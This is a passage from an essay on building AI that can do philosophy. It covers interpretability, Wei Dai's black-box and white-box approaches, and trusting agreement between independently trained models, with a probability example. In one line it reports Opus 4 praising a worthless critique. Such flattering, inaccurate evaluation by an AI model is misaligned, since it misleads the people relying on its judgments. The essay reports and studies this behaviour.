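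The other is to inspect the reasoning process. Two models might both refuse to flatter a customer into buying insurance, one because flattery would bypass the customer's judgment and the other because the word "insurance" often appeared in training examples about manipulation. Only the first is likely to refuse when the product is a holiday instead. Tools that reveal what a model is responding to could distinguish the two, and could also help show whether a model uses the philosophical reasoning it is capable of.

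Carlsmith wants AI help with all of this. He suggests that developers first build systems that don't go rogue, and then use them to work on the harder philosophical cases. He again makes an exception for manipulation, because it can't wait until then.

### Learning from philosophers or specifying philosophy

Wei Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) distinguishes two ways to build an AI that can do philosophy. In the black-box approach, developers have the AI draw on the minds of human philosophers without understanding what philosophers are doing. In the white-box approach, they understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. (The third approach in the title is to solve all the philosophical problems in advance, which would require people to foresee every problem the AI might ever meet.)

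The escalating ladder is mostly a black-box method, because it relies on philosophers to recognise good arguments and doesn't require anyone to say what makes them good. Shulman's plan is partly white-box, since people write down rules of reasoning, but test results decide which rules to use. The simulation of reflective equilibrium is a small white-box model. Anyone can read its formula and see why the agent gave up a judgment, but nobody knows whether the formula describes good philosophy.

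Dai objected to the black-box approach because it is hard to test and debug something you don't understand. He also worried that some designs, including Christiano's indirect normativity, would need superhuman power before they could solve any philosophical problem, so nobody could test them safely beforehand. A commenter answered that people could develop and test the black box separately, by simulating human brains. Dai replied that cruder brain-inspired AI would probably arrive first.

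Language models have weakened the worry about testing, because they learned from what philosophers wrote and researchers can test them long before they are superhuman. Debugging is still difficult. When Opus 4 praised the worthless critique about Aunt Dahlia, Cooper and colleagues could identify its confusion, but not which part of its training to change.

Dai thought the white-box approach was perhaps the most promising, because so few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence it was too hard. He added that the lack of visible progress gave little reason for optimism.

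### When different models agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs by different methods and trusting them where they agree. If they were all finding the truth, they should agree, and AIs trained by very different methods seem unlikely to make the same mistake.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each model has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the chance that they are right is about 99%. Now suppose that half the time they all repeat the same answer from a shared body of text, and that this answer is also right 70% of the time. The other half of the time, they answer independently. If all five agree, the chance that they are right is now only 74%, compared with 70% for a single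 model.

Today's models are probably closer to the second case, because developers train them on much of the same text and often on other models' output. Dhoot and colleagues started from four models, made by Google and Alibaba, and all four agreed with evidential decision theory (63% to 74% of the time) more often than with causal decision theory (43% to 46%). This might be because the arguments for the evidential theory are better, or because its defenders wrote more of the training text about Newcomb's problem.

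Models that reason by different rules still aren't independent if they learned their intuitions from the same text. A developer could get more independence by training models on text from different periods or languages, although models trained only on old text are still weak reasoners. The developer could also check how common the shared answer is in the training text. If most of the text rejects a view and the models accept it, they are less likely to be copying, though similar reward training could still have pushed them all toward it. The developer could then ask each model for the argument that led it to the view and have philosophers try to refute that argument.
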